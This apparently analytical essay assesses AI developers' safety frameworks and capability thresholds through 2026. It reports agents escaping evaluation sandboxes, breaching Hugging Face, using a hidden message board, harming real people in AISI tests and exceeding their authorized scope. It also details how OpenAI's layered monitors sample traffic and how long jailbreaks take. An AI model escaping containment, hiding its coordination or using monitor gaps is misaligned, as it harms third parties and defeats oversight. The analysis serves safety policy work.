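This argument has the same weakness as Google's case for SL2+. Even if few employees could steal the weights, the risk isn't necessarily small, because one thief can publish them for everyone. In the worked example, the limit allows a 0.25% chance a year that the attackers obtain a stolen copy. If ten employees could steal the weights and each had a 1 in 2,000 chance a year of doing so and publishing them, the total would be about 0.5%, twice the limit. Those figures are invented, and the real chance could be far lower.

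The policy now covers insiders again. For developers past the automated AI research threshold, version 3.4 recommends security strong enough that even malicious employees with maximal access, including the chief executive, gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it alone.

### The dropped pause pledge

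Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's measures would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with the separate company plans and industry recommendations described earlier.

In an appendix, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard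 that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Suppose Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research but lacks adequate safeguards, and a careless competitor is three months behind. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to stop until the safeguards were good enough. Under the current text, it may continue, because it isn't far enough ahead for the first duty to apply and its competitor isn't careful enough for the second. The pledge therefore no longer covers the kind of race that worries most people who are concerned about races.

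Both duties also apply only to models past the automated AI research threshold. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen would trigger neither duty if it couldn't speed up AI research enough to cross that threshold.

The new text is stricter in other respects. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and say whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it argues that industry-wide risk is high but its own models add little, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public. When that argument is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

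Version 3.0 therefore has looser rules about stopping and stricter rules about explaining. The explanations have already exposed weak reasoning. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and METR's own research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Even thezvi, a frequent critic, wrote about the next report, in August, that he had been wrong to doubt the value of the exercise. He found in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have withheld. But Anthropic had previously pledged to stop a model, and a bad review doesn't do that.

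Anthropic's case for the change is mainly about competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes that no careful developer had yet paused and lost ground to careless ones, so it dropped the pledge before it had to choose between honoring it and keeping pace with competitors.

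In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, defended the company's freedom to revise its policy. He pointed out that Anthropic could always change the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also acknowledged that readers could easily have thought the company was making commitments it couldn't later drop. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

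Both can be right. The pledge was never a binding criterion, but even a nonbinding pledge has some force, because the company has to abandon it publicly and with its board's approval. Anthropic already did so in the February revision, so it would no longer be breaking a pledge if it went ahead with inadequate safeguards while a rival was close behind.

The April 2026 version states explicitly that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks this is right. Anthropic said it already had this freedom, and the clause does not require it to do anything for any model.

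### Moving the upper thresholds

Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the most immediate risks from misaligned behavior and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the threshold but said that ruling that out was getting harder. Two weeks later, its new policy had no entry-level threshold, only a much higher one for automated research.

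A model therefore no longer meets the research threshold if it could do all of a junior researcher's work but could neither replace the whole research staff nor double the pace of progress. If Anthropic relies heavily on such a model and gives it access to sensitive systems, the model probably reaches the separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and Risk Reports have to cover the danger of sabotage. The required analysis is thus similar under both texts, although the research threshold is now much higher.

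Anthropic then revised the higher threshold twice. The February wording described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to include doubling researchers' productivity, and the April version ruled that out. The July revision, version 3.4, also excludes cases where AI doubles the rate of progress only relative to what it would otherwise have been. Suppose algorithms and computing power together used to improve ninefold a year. Other sources of progress then decline, so the yearly improvement would now be threefold without AI tools, but is still ninefold with them. AI has doubled the rate, since two threefold gains make a ninefold one, but progress is no faster than before.

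Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady rate of progress gives no strong reason to expect acceleration. This reasoning is coherent and looks consistent with the February wording, which compared progress with a historical period. The July change seems to have ruled out an unintended reading more than it made the threshold stricter. Still, both clarifications excluded a reading under which the threshold would have been easier to reach.

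By then, the estimated speedup of Anthropic's research was so close to the twofold threshold that the choice of baseline could decide whether it had been crossed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Zinner, METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that the company's own figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the revised definition took effect, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

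The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons also changed. In March 2025 it covered models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. Under the May 2026 revision, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace the scarce experts such work depends on and the weapon could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic said the new wording matched the threat better.

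A model that greatly speeds up a state program without replacing its leading specialist would have met the 2025 definition but may not meet the 2026 one. However, the new definition covers some users the old one didn't mention, such as a private team with millions of dollars and a few recent PhDs. The consequence of crossing the threshold is also milder now. In 2025, crossing it called for safeguards beyond ASL-3. The current plan is to apply protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 to more kinds of use, so protections no stronger than ASL-3 would comply.

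### What Anthropic triggered in November 2026

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy just before its stock market debut. The primary source is a passage in the company's prospectus, which Anthropic rewrote twice in about two weeks. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the automated AI research threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it, based on expected progress. It also deleted a sentence saying it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page two days later.

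The decision came days after METR published an analysis of Anthropic's internal data. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy. He accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. HeadTopics' *Anthropic impulsa IA autoevolutiva ante alertas de riesgos catastróficos* describes the trigger as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in one year. This is the February wording, which is no longer in force.

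What does crossing the threshold oblige Anthropic to do? The policy lists these plans:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internal workings;
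- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug bounty programs combined;
- report on all of this, with a review by at least one qualified and disinterested outsider.

A company that did all five would be considerably safer than one that did none. But part of the work had started long before the trigger. Anthropic reported in April that it had already launched the security projects. None of the five requires a pause, and Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run, announced at the end of November, was separate from them.

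There is also a gap between the trigger and some of the policy's duties. The duties to delay and to get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross the automated research threshold. But the November determination is based on the company's overall pace and names no model, and Anthropic had just said that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably didn't cross the threshold. A strict reader could conclude that the company has met the threshold but none of its models has. The first duty to delay narrows this gap because it also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and the determination is about future models. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy where judgment is needed, so outsiders can't settle whether the duties apply unless Anthropic publishes its answer.

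Critics focused more on the direction of Anthropic's research than on the wording. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a statement condemning the company's pursuit of recursive self-improvement. Signatories included the author Steven Pinker and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Techkoll reports that the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling prospective investors that self-improvement is the company's competitive advantage. The accusation about investors is Tegmark's own. A sentence in a prospectus can both warn of a danger and advertise a lead over competitors, so investors may welcome a threshold that is meant as a warning.

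### Corrections or excuses

Companies have a good general argument for revising their thresholds. They wrote the first ones for systems that didn't exist, so some of their guesses were bound to be wrong. Anthropic describes its policy as an attempt to address risks that aren't present at the time of writing. Critics reply that the guesses seem to turn out wrong just as a model is about to make the thresholds burdensome, and the timing of Anthropic's revisions gives this criticism some support.

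| Revision | What was happening | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: full tests every six months instead of three | It had finished its latest tests three days late | Frequent deadlines led to worse tests |
| March 2025: no duty to define the next level's tests in advance | It released its first model under ASL-3 within two months | Thresholds don't fall into neat groups |
| May 2025: sophisticated insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | It first applied ASL-3 that month | Insider theft adds little to the risk |
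| February 2026: no entry-level research threshold | Two weeks earlier it had said the threshold was hard to rule out | None specific to this threshold in the changelog |
| July 2026: steady progress doesn't count as acceleration | Its acceleration was close to twofold | The threshold should catch runaway self-improvement |

All five changes made a requirement easier to meet or a threshold harder to reach, but that alone doesn't prove the critics right. Companies learn most about a threshold when a model gets near it, so honest corrections would also be most common then. And a company that starts with deliberately cautious thresholds should expect to relax more of them than it tightens.

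A better sign is whether the stated reason depends on anything the company has learned. The change to the testing interval does reasonably well on this measure, because Anthropic had tried the three-month schedule and found that it produced rushed work. The company volunteered that it had missed a deadline by three days. It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which supports the claim that the teams needed more time. Of all these revisions, the insider exclusion fits the critics' account best. Anthropic's explanation for it doesn't depend on any evidence from the spring of 2025, and the company had revised the same policy six weeks earlier without changing the footnote.

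The pause pledge fits neither account well. It contained no estimate of dangerous abilities for new evidence to correct, and as far as the public record shows, no model was about to trigger a pause. Anthropic changed its mind about whether one developer should bind itself when others don't. People can reasonably disagree with that decision, but the argument that early thresholds were guesses doesn't justify it.

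November's determination counts in Anthropic's favor, because a company that simply moved each threshold as it came near could have moved this one again or waited for firmer data. Anthropic declared the threshold met shortly before selling shares, even though the researchers closest to the evidence had leaned the other way about July. However, the admission also had much less serious consequences than it would have had a year earlier, when Anthropic's pledge not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards was still in force. Not having to stop may have made it easier for the company to be honest about crossing the threshold.

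Anthropic says it will strive not to make the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It makes no such promise about its capability thresholds, and it would help to extend the promise to them. After each revision to the thresholds, Anthropic could also judge the next model it releases under both the old and the new wording. For example, it placed Claude Opus 5.5 below the novel weapons threshold in September 2026. With a second verdict under the March 2025 definition, readers would have known whether the model or the wording accounted for the result.

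## Whether stricter thresholds have reduced risk

A threshold becomes stricter if a less capable model can reach it, or if reaching it requires the developer to do more. Either change lowers the chance of harm only if the threshold applies before the model does any damage and leads to safeguards that the developer wouldn't have used anyway. Those safeguards must also work, and the people they stop must not simply find another way to do the same harm.

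If one condition fails completely, the others can't make up for it. Suppose a threshold applies in time to 80% of the harm a model would otherwise cause, and the developer would have left 80% of that harm without safeguards if the threshold didn't exist. Suppose also that the new safeguards stop 90% of the harm they cover, and that half of the attackers they stop give up while the rest succeed with another model. The threshold then prevents 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 29%, of the harm. If all the stopped attackers succeeded with another model, it would prevent none.

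### Harm before any release decision

The best-known harm of 2026 from a frontier model happened in July, during an internal cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI. The company's agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The agents ran on a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data.

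A rule about releasing models could not have prevented the incident, because nobody was deciding whether to release one. OpenAI's High threshold requires most safeguards only at deployment. Its Critical threshold requires them earlier, but OpenAI first said on 7 August, after the damage was done, that a model might have reached it. That model, Astra, played no part in the incident.

A lower Critical threshold might have brought the research model under stricter controls in time, but OpenAI also had warnings that didn't depend on measuring the model's abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A month earlier, another team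 had seen an agent using the board and agents going online without permission. OpenAI had no rule that an evaluation must stop when agents leave their assigned environment, and lowering a capability threshold would not have added one.

OpenAI also had monitors for misaligned behavior, but they weren't running in those evaluations. It concluded in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the activity as unsafe. So the failure was partly due to existing safeguards not being applied, as with Anthropic's missing filters on conversations with contractors.

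OpenAI first paused any work with frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company then restored a more limited way of running code and reviewed workloads one by one before letting them resume. It also reduced employees' and systems' standing access and removed potentially vulnerable shared services. By the end of October, it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, along with all internal use of Codex, its coding tool.

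OpenAI's monitoring has several layers, each more expensive to run than the last. Lightweight classifiers look for worrying patterns inside the model, a second model reviews the conversation and the tools used, and an investigating agent reads the full history of anything that still looks suspicious. Because the classifiers may miss new kinds of misbehavior, OpenAI also sends the second model a random 5% of the traffic they didn't flag. If the classifiers always missed a certain kind of misbehavior, and OpenAI drew its samples independently, an agent would have to misbehave 14 times before the chance of at least one review exceeded 50%.

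OpenAI replayed the recorded incident through its new monitoring system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result has been widely repeated, including in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. It is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI ran the replay itself, has published no independent check of it, and knew what had happened when it built the monitors. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and in June someone received one and let the test continue.

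The escape of 20 September was a better test because it was unplanned. The monitors caught it in minutes, but OpenAI took hours to stop the run, so detection had improved more than the response. Afterwards, OpenAI temporarily isolated an internal prototype and encrypted its weights, according to РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrusted AI, also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's security systems and found weaknesses.

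OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning come closer to a rule about behavior. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognize that they are being tested, to set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress, and to have a system that automatically pauses a run before it causes harm. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

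Tests at the UK's AI Security Institute also caused trouble, as OpenAI's had. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which agents had internet access, to match the tools an attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, far outside their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the end of September, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and reconsidering its test design.

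These incidents complicate the case for stricter thresholds. To apply a threshold, a developer has to test for the dangerous ability, and a realistic test gives the model the tools and freedom to do damage. If a stricter rule doubles the number of these tests without improving containment, it also roughly doubles the opportunities for a model to escape.

### Whether a threshold brings new safeguards

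A framework that requires little of a company can't do much to reduce risk. The most detailed assessment of these requirements is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the AI risk management organization SaferAI. It scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, for the May 2025 version of its policy, and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of their shortfall without inventing anything new.

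Companies scored especially low on setting a risk tolerance, the most risk they will accept. OpenAI got 16%, behind Meta's 22%, partly because it hadn't said what probability of severe harm it would tolerate. No company scored above 10% on setting measurable standards for deployment safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. So under most frameworks, a company must have adequate safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, but nobody outside the company can measure whether it does.

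The study can't show whether any of these companies is safe, because it covers only documents. A company with careful engineers and a short framework scores badly, while one that makes good promises and breaks them scores well. The researchers cite xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual document for doing so. They also scored whether a framework had a process but not how good it was, so a threshold that no model would ever reach could still earn marks. Some of the scores involve judgment, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Most importantly for the question of risk, the researchers explicitly assume that better frameworks reduce risk and don't test whether they do.

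In one case in the study, xAI drafted a framework with specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and the final framework, released in August, had no such thresholds. Had xAI kept them, it would have had to act or explain itself, so dropping them removed any benefit from the stricter draft.

There is better evidence that thresholds add safeguards in biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports results from the AI Security Institute's red team, which Davies leads and which tries to break through AI models' safeguards. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse, and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Because both figures come from the same model, its general ability can't explain the thirtyfold difference. The developer must have worked much harder on safeguards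 for biology, the risk for which frameworks most often set a threshold.

Davies also found that, across the systems the team tested, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. He attributed the improvements to effort and investment. Since safeguards don't improve automatically as models become more capable, something like a threshold is needed to make companies invest in them.

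A company may adopt safeguards for reasons other than a threshold. It might protect against biological misuse because it fears a scandal or a lawsuit, and write a biological threshold for the same reason. The threshold would then record a decision that the company had already made. This makes it hard to attribute safeguards to thresholds, as Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards illustrate. The Anthropic Risk Report lists seven kinds of measures for models under ASL-3, including real-time classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty program and rapid response to newly discovered attacks. Many software companies run bug bounties even though no safety level requires them.

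The causes of OpenAI's actions in August are clearer. The company paused code-running workloads because of the Hugging Face incident, but it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools after finding that the model might have Critical capabilities. OpenAI might well have extended the monitoring eventually, but the threshold probably led it to do so sooner.

### How well the safeguards work

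In October 2026, Anthropic reorganized access to its models' cyber abilities into three tiers for verified users and tested Claude Opus 5.5 with the safeguards for some of those tiers. The test used a benchmark of ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* gives the results.

| Access | Intended for | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
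|---|---|---|---|
| No special access | Everyone else | 50 of 50, at the first prompt | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | Teams protecting their own systems | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testers | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

Every row uses the same model, so the safeguards account for the difference. They cut the success rate from 68% to 8% at the Defense tier and to zero for ordinary users. This is among the clearest published demonstrations that a model can have a dangerous ability that most users can't use.

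If all 50 attempts were independent, zero successes would rule out a success rate above about 6% with 95% confidence, which means the safeguards would stop at least 91% of the successes seen at the Red Team tier. But the attempts covered only ten different challenges. If the repeats added no information, the test would rule out only a rate above 26%, and the minimum reduction would fall to about 62%. Both figures are well below the 99.75% in the worked example, though the real reduction could be that high.

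Benchmark prompts also contain undisguised requests, whereas an attacker will hide what they are asking for. The tiers add another risk because protection at the Red Team tier depends on verifying the user's identity. Someone who successfully posed as a security firm would not have been blocked in any of these 50 trials. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain data to monitor for misuse, with some exceptions for companies already approved for zero data retention.

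Tests by determined attackers are less reassuring. In its announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government said that the time the institute's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Davies said that the time for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, a 42-fold increase, so the two statements probably rest on the same tests and shouldn't count as separate evidence. According to both, the team eventually got through every system it tried.

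Progress since then is hard to see. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the same team had broken the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The comparison with the seven hours in Davies's talk is only rough, since the models and the kinds of request may differ. Still, both times fall far short of METR's template, under which biological safeguards should withstand thousands of hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak.

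A six-hour delay matters more against some attackers than others. A novice without the institute's skills and automated tools may never get through, while a criminal group with a few good programmers can easily spend a week on it. Anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can also publish it, and until the developer notices and fixes the problem, others need only minutes to use it. The speed of repair may therefore matter as much as the time it takes to find the first jailbreak.

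The safeguards also vary widely between companies. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, but getting reliable help from Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each.

This ranking fits SaferAI's. The two models whose safeguards held came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the two highest framework scores, and the two whose safeguards broke came from Google and xAI, which scored much lower. This doesn't prove that good frameworks produce good safeguards. There are six ways to choose two companies out of four, so the match had a one in six chance of arising by luck. A company that takes misuse seriously may also write a better framework and build better safeguards without one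 causing the other. Google has had capability thresholds since 2024, and they alone didn't make Gemini 3.1 Pro hard to break.

There is less evidence about the newest models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the AI Security Institute is now evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In September, however, no organization outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, so the institute could not test that model's safeguards.

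Safeguards also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the July breach, commercial models refused to help, because a filter can't easily tell someone studying an attack from someone preparing one. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), on their own systems. The attacking agents had not been limited in this way, because OpenAI had switched off their refusals for the test. Verified access tiers are a sensible answer to this problem, provided that approval comes quickly enough to be useful in an emergency.

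### Where the danger goes instead

If a model refuses to help an attacker, the cheapest alternative is another company's model. By FAR.AI's figures, an attacker refused by Claude or GPT in July could have gotten help from Grok or Gemini for less than $300, though those models may have been less capable in some respects. Anthropic therefore can't reduce the risk from such an attacker much by making Claude's safeguards even stricter. Raising the weakest model's safeguards to the standard of the others would reduce the risk more, and FAR.AI published a minimum standard for this purpose, made up entirely of defenses that some developers already use.

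Open-weight models are harder to control because their developers can't monitor users or withdraw access. Davies's team also found them 15 times easier to compromise than closed models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber abilities as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

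Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM, signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework when SaferAI did its study. DeepSeek had not signed the commitments or published a framework. A stricter threshold at Anthropic or OpenAI does not bind Zhipu or DeepSeek.

In the worked example, an unprotected model adds 0.04 attacks a year. If a closed model with that ability has perfect safeguards, and an open model that is just as useful to attackers appears four to seven months later, the safeguards prevent between 0.013 and 0.023 attacks before the open model makes them irrelevant. With the older gap of six to ten months, they would have prevented between 0.02 and 0.033. At the midpoints of these ranges, the same safeguards prevent almost a third fewer attacks under the narrower gap.

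That calculation is for a single model. A new frontier model arrives every few months, and if each has strong safeguards, attackers are always limited to models several months old. How much this delay helps depends on what defenders do in the meantime, and in cybersecurity they can do a lot. Between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security, partners in Anthropic's restricted-access program Project Glasswing used its Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October, and more than 33,000 of the flaws are rated critical or high severity. Not all of these flaws have necessarily been fixed, but attackers using a comparable open model can't exploit any that defenders repaired before its release.

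The same argument is much weaker in biology. Software makers can release a fix within days, whereas vaccines and treatments usually take far longer than seven months to develop and distribute. The institute's figures also cover only cyber abilities. The gap in biology could be wider or narrower, and developers may be able to widen it by removing dangerous material from open models' training data.

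Displacement can also distort measurements of safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in late 2026. An assessor gives a jailbreak zero to three points on each of four measures, two for how serious it is and two for how easy it is to find and use. The most important measure is how much the attacker gains over what other tools already offer, so the same jailbreak will score lower as those tools improve. The scale is a reasonable way to decide which failures to fix first, but if the industry reported fewer severe jailbreaks in 2028 than in 2026, the drop wouldn't show whether safeguards had become stronger or freely available models had become more dangerous. The scale is still a draft, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet.

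### Changes in conduct and changes in harm

Companies have changed what they do. OpenAI has said that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases", and that meeting its higher security standards has caused significant costs and delays to its research. Since at least GPT-5.5, it has also offered cyber abilities at different levels of access. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes one version for everyone, one for verified defenders and one for specialized work such as authorized penetration testing. It is less clear how many of these changes came from thresholds.

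| Change | Immediate cause | Did a capability threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools | The finding that Astra might be Critical | Yes |
| OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cyber functions to vetted users | The confirmed Critical rating | Yes, though OpenAI chose this safeguard |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra | Partly |
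| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authorized scope in tests | No |
| The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests | Its own incident | No |
| Anthropic delayed its next large training run | A decision to improve security and alignment first | No |

Half of these steps were unrelated to a threshold, and two of the three pauses in the table followed an incident. In 2026, developers and testers seem to have stopped work because of an incident at least as often as because a model became too capable.

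No public record links a mass-casualty attack to a frontier model, but this is very weak evidence that stricter thresholds have reduced harm. In the worked example, a model with no safeguards adds an average of one attack every 25 years. The chance of seeing no additional attack in two years would be about 92% for that model and almost 100% for one with excellent safeguards. It would take about 75 years without an additional attack to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below the unprotected one. Counting catastrophes is therefore neither a workable nor an acceptable way to find out whether thresholds work.

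Smaller incidents are more informative because there are more of them. Aviation authorities likewise learn from near misses without waiting for crashes. But counts of AI incidents can't yet show a trend, because developers watch their models far more closely than they did a year ago, and closer monitoring turns up more incidents even if the models behave no worse. If OpenAI published the rate of serious alerts its monitors confirmed per million hours of agent activity, readers could see whether it fell after the company cut off internet access during training.

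### Reduction or relabeling

Dario Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends mostly on the choices of the people who build it, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". As quoted by thezvi, he says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission. He also says that he asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. On this account, a stricter threshold at one company can lower risk at several.

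The evidence from biology is probably the best support for the view that stricter thresholds have reduced risk. Safeguards became much harder to break on some models, were strongest in an area that frameworks single out, and didn't improve merely because models got smarter. If thresholds were only labels, it would be hard to explain why a company would put so much more effort into biological requests than into other harmful ones. OpenAI's extra monitoring of Astra is another example. It cost money, and OpenAI began it upon finding that the model might be Critical, before it was sure.

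Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, is the most persistent critic. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from economic and social effects. But he considers the industry's highest standard "woefully inadequate" for what comes next, and argues that Anthropic draws others into a race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. He also doubts that required risk reports and audits would restrain a company that wanted to evade them, and says xAI and Meta could game them.

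SaferAI's researchers similarly think current frameworks may be more useful for a company's own learning than for holding it to account, because companies have kept too much discretion over when to stop and what counts as adequate. Two of the frameworks became less specific during the study, and neither company gave clear reasons. This criticism is milder than the charge of relabeling, since a framework that helps a company learn can still prevent harm.

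When a company relies on its staff's judgment, that judgment will sometimes be bad, and outsiders can't tell in advance when. In June, OpenAI's staff received a warning, had the discretion to stop, and carried on. Amodei's side answers the complaint about discretion by arguing, fairly, that a vague rule can change behavior if the staff take it seriously, as OpenAI's did in August.

Critics who say thresholds only rename risks also object strongly when Anthropic loosens its thresholds, but that objection makes sense only if the old wording might have forced the company to act. A better version of their argument is that thresholds constrain companies at lower levels, where the safeguards are manageable, but fail to do so at the upper levels, where compliance would mean stopping. Anthropic's record fits this fairly well. It applied ASL-3 safeguards to real models despite the burden, but by the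 time it declared that it had met its automated research threshold, its policy no longer required an unconditional pause. OpenAI's record fits less well, since it held back some of its work on Astra at the highest cyber level, though only for weeks.

Outsiders could settle part of this disagreement with tests they already know how to run. If a threshold brings new safeguards, the time needed to break a model's protections should jump when the developer first decides that its models have crossed the threshold, and much more so in the risk area that the threshold covers than in others. If only the label changes, the time should rise gradually or not at all. The AI Security Institute has measured these times across several generations of models. Sorting them by risk area and by the date of each crossing would take modest work, provided that developers keep giving the institute access.
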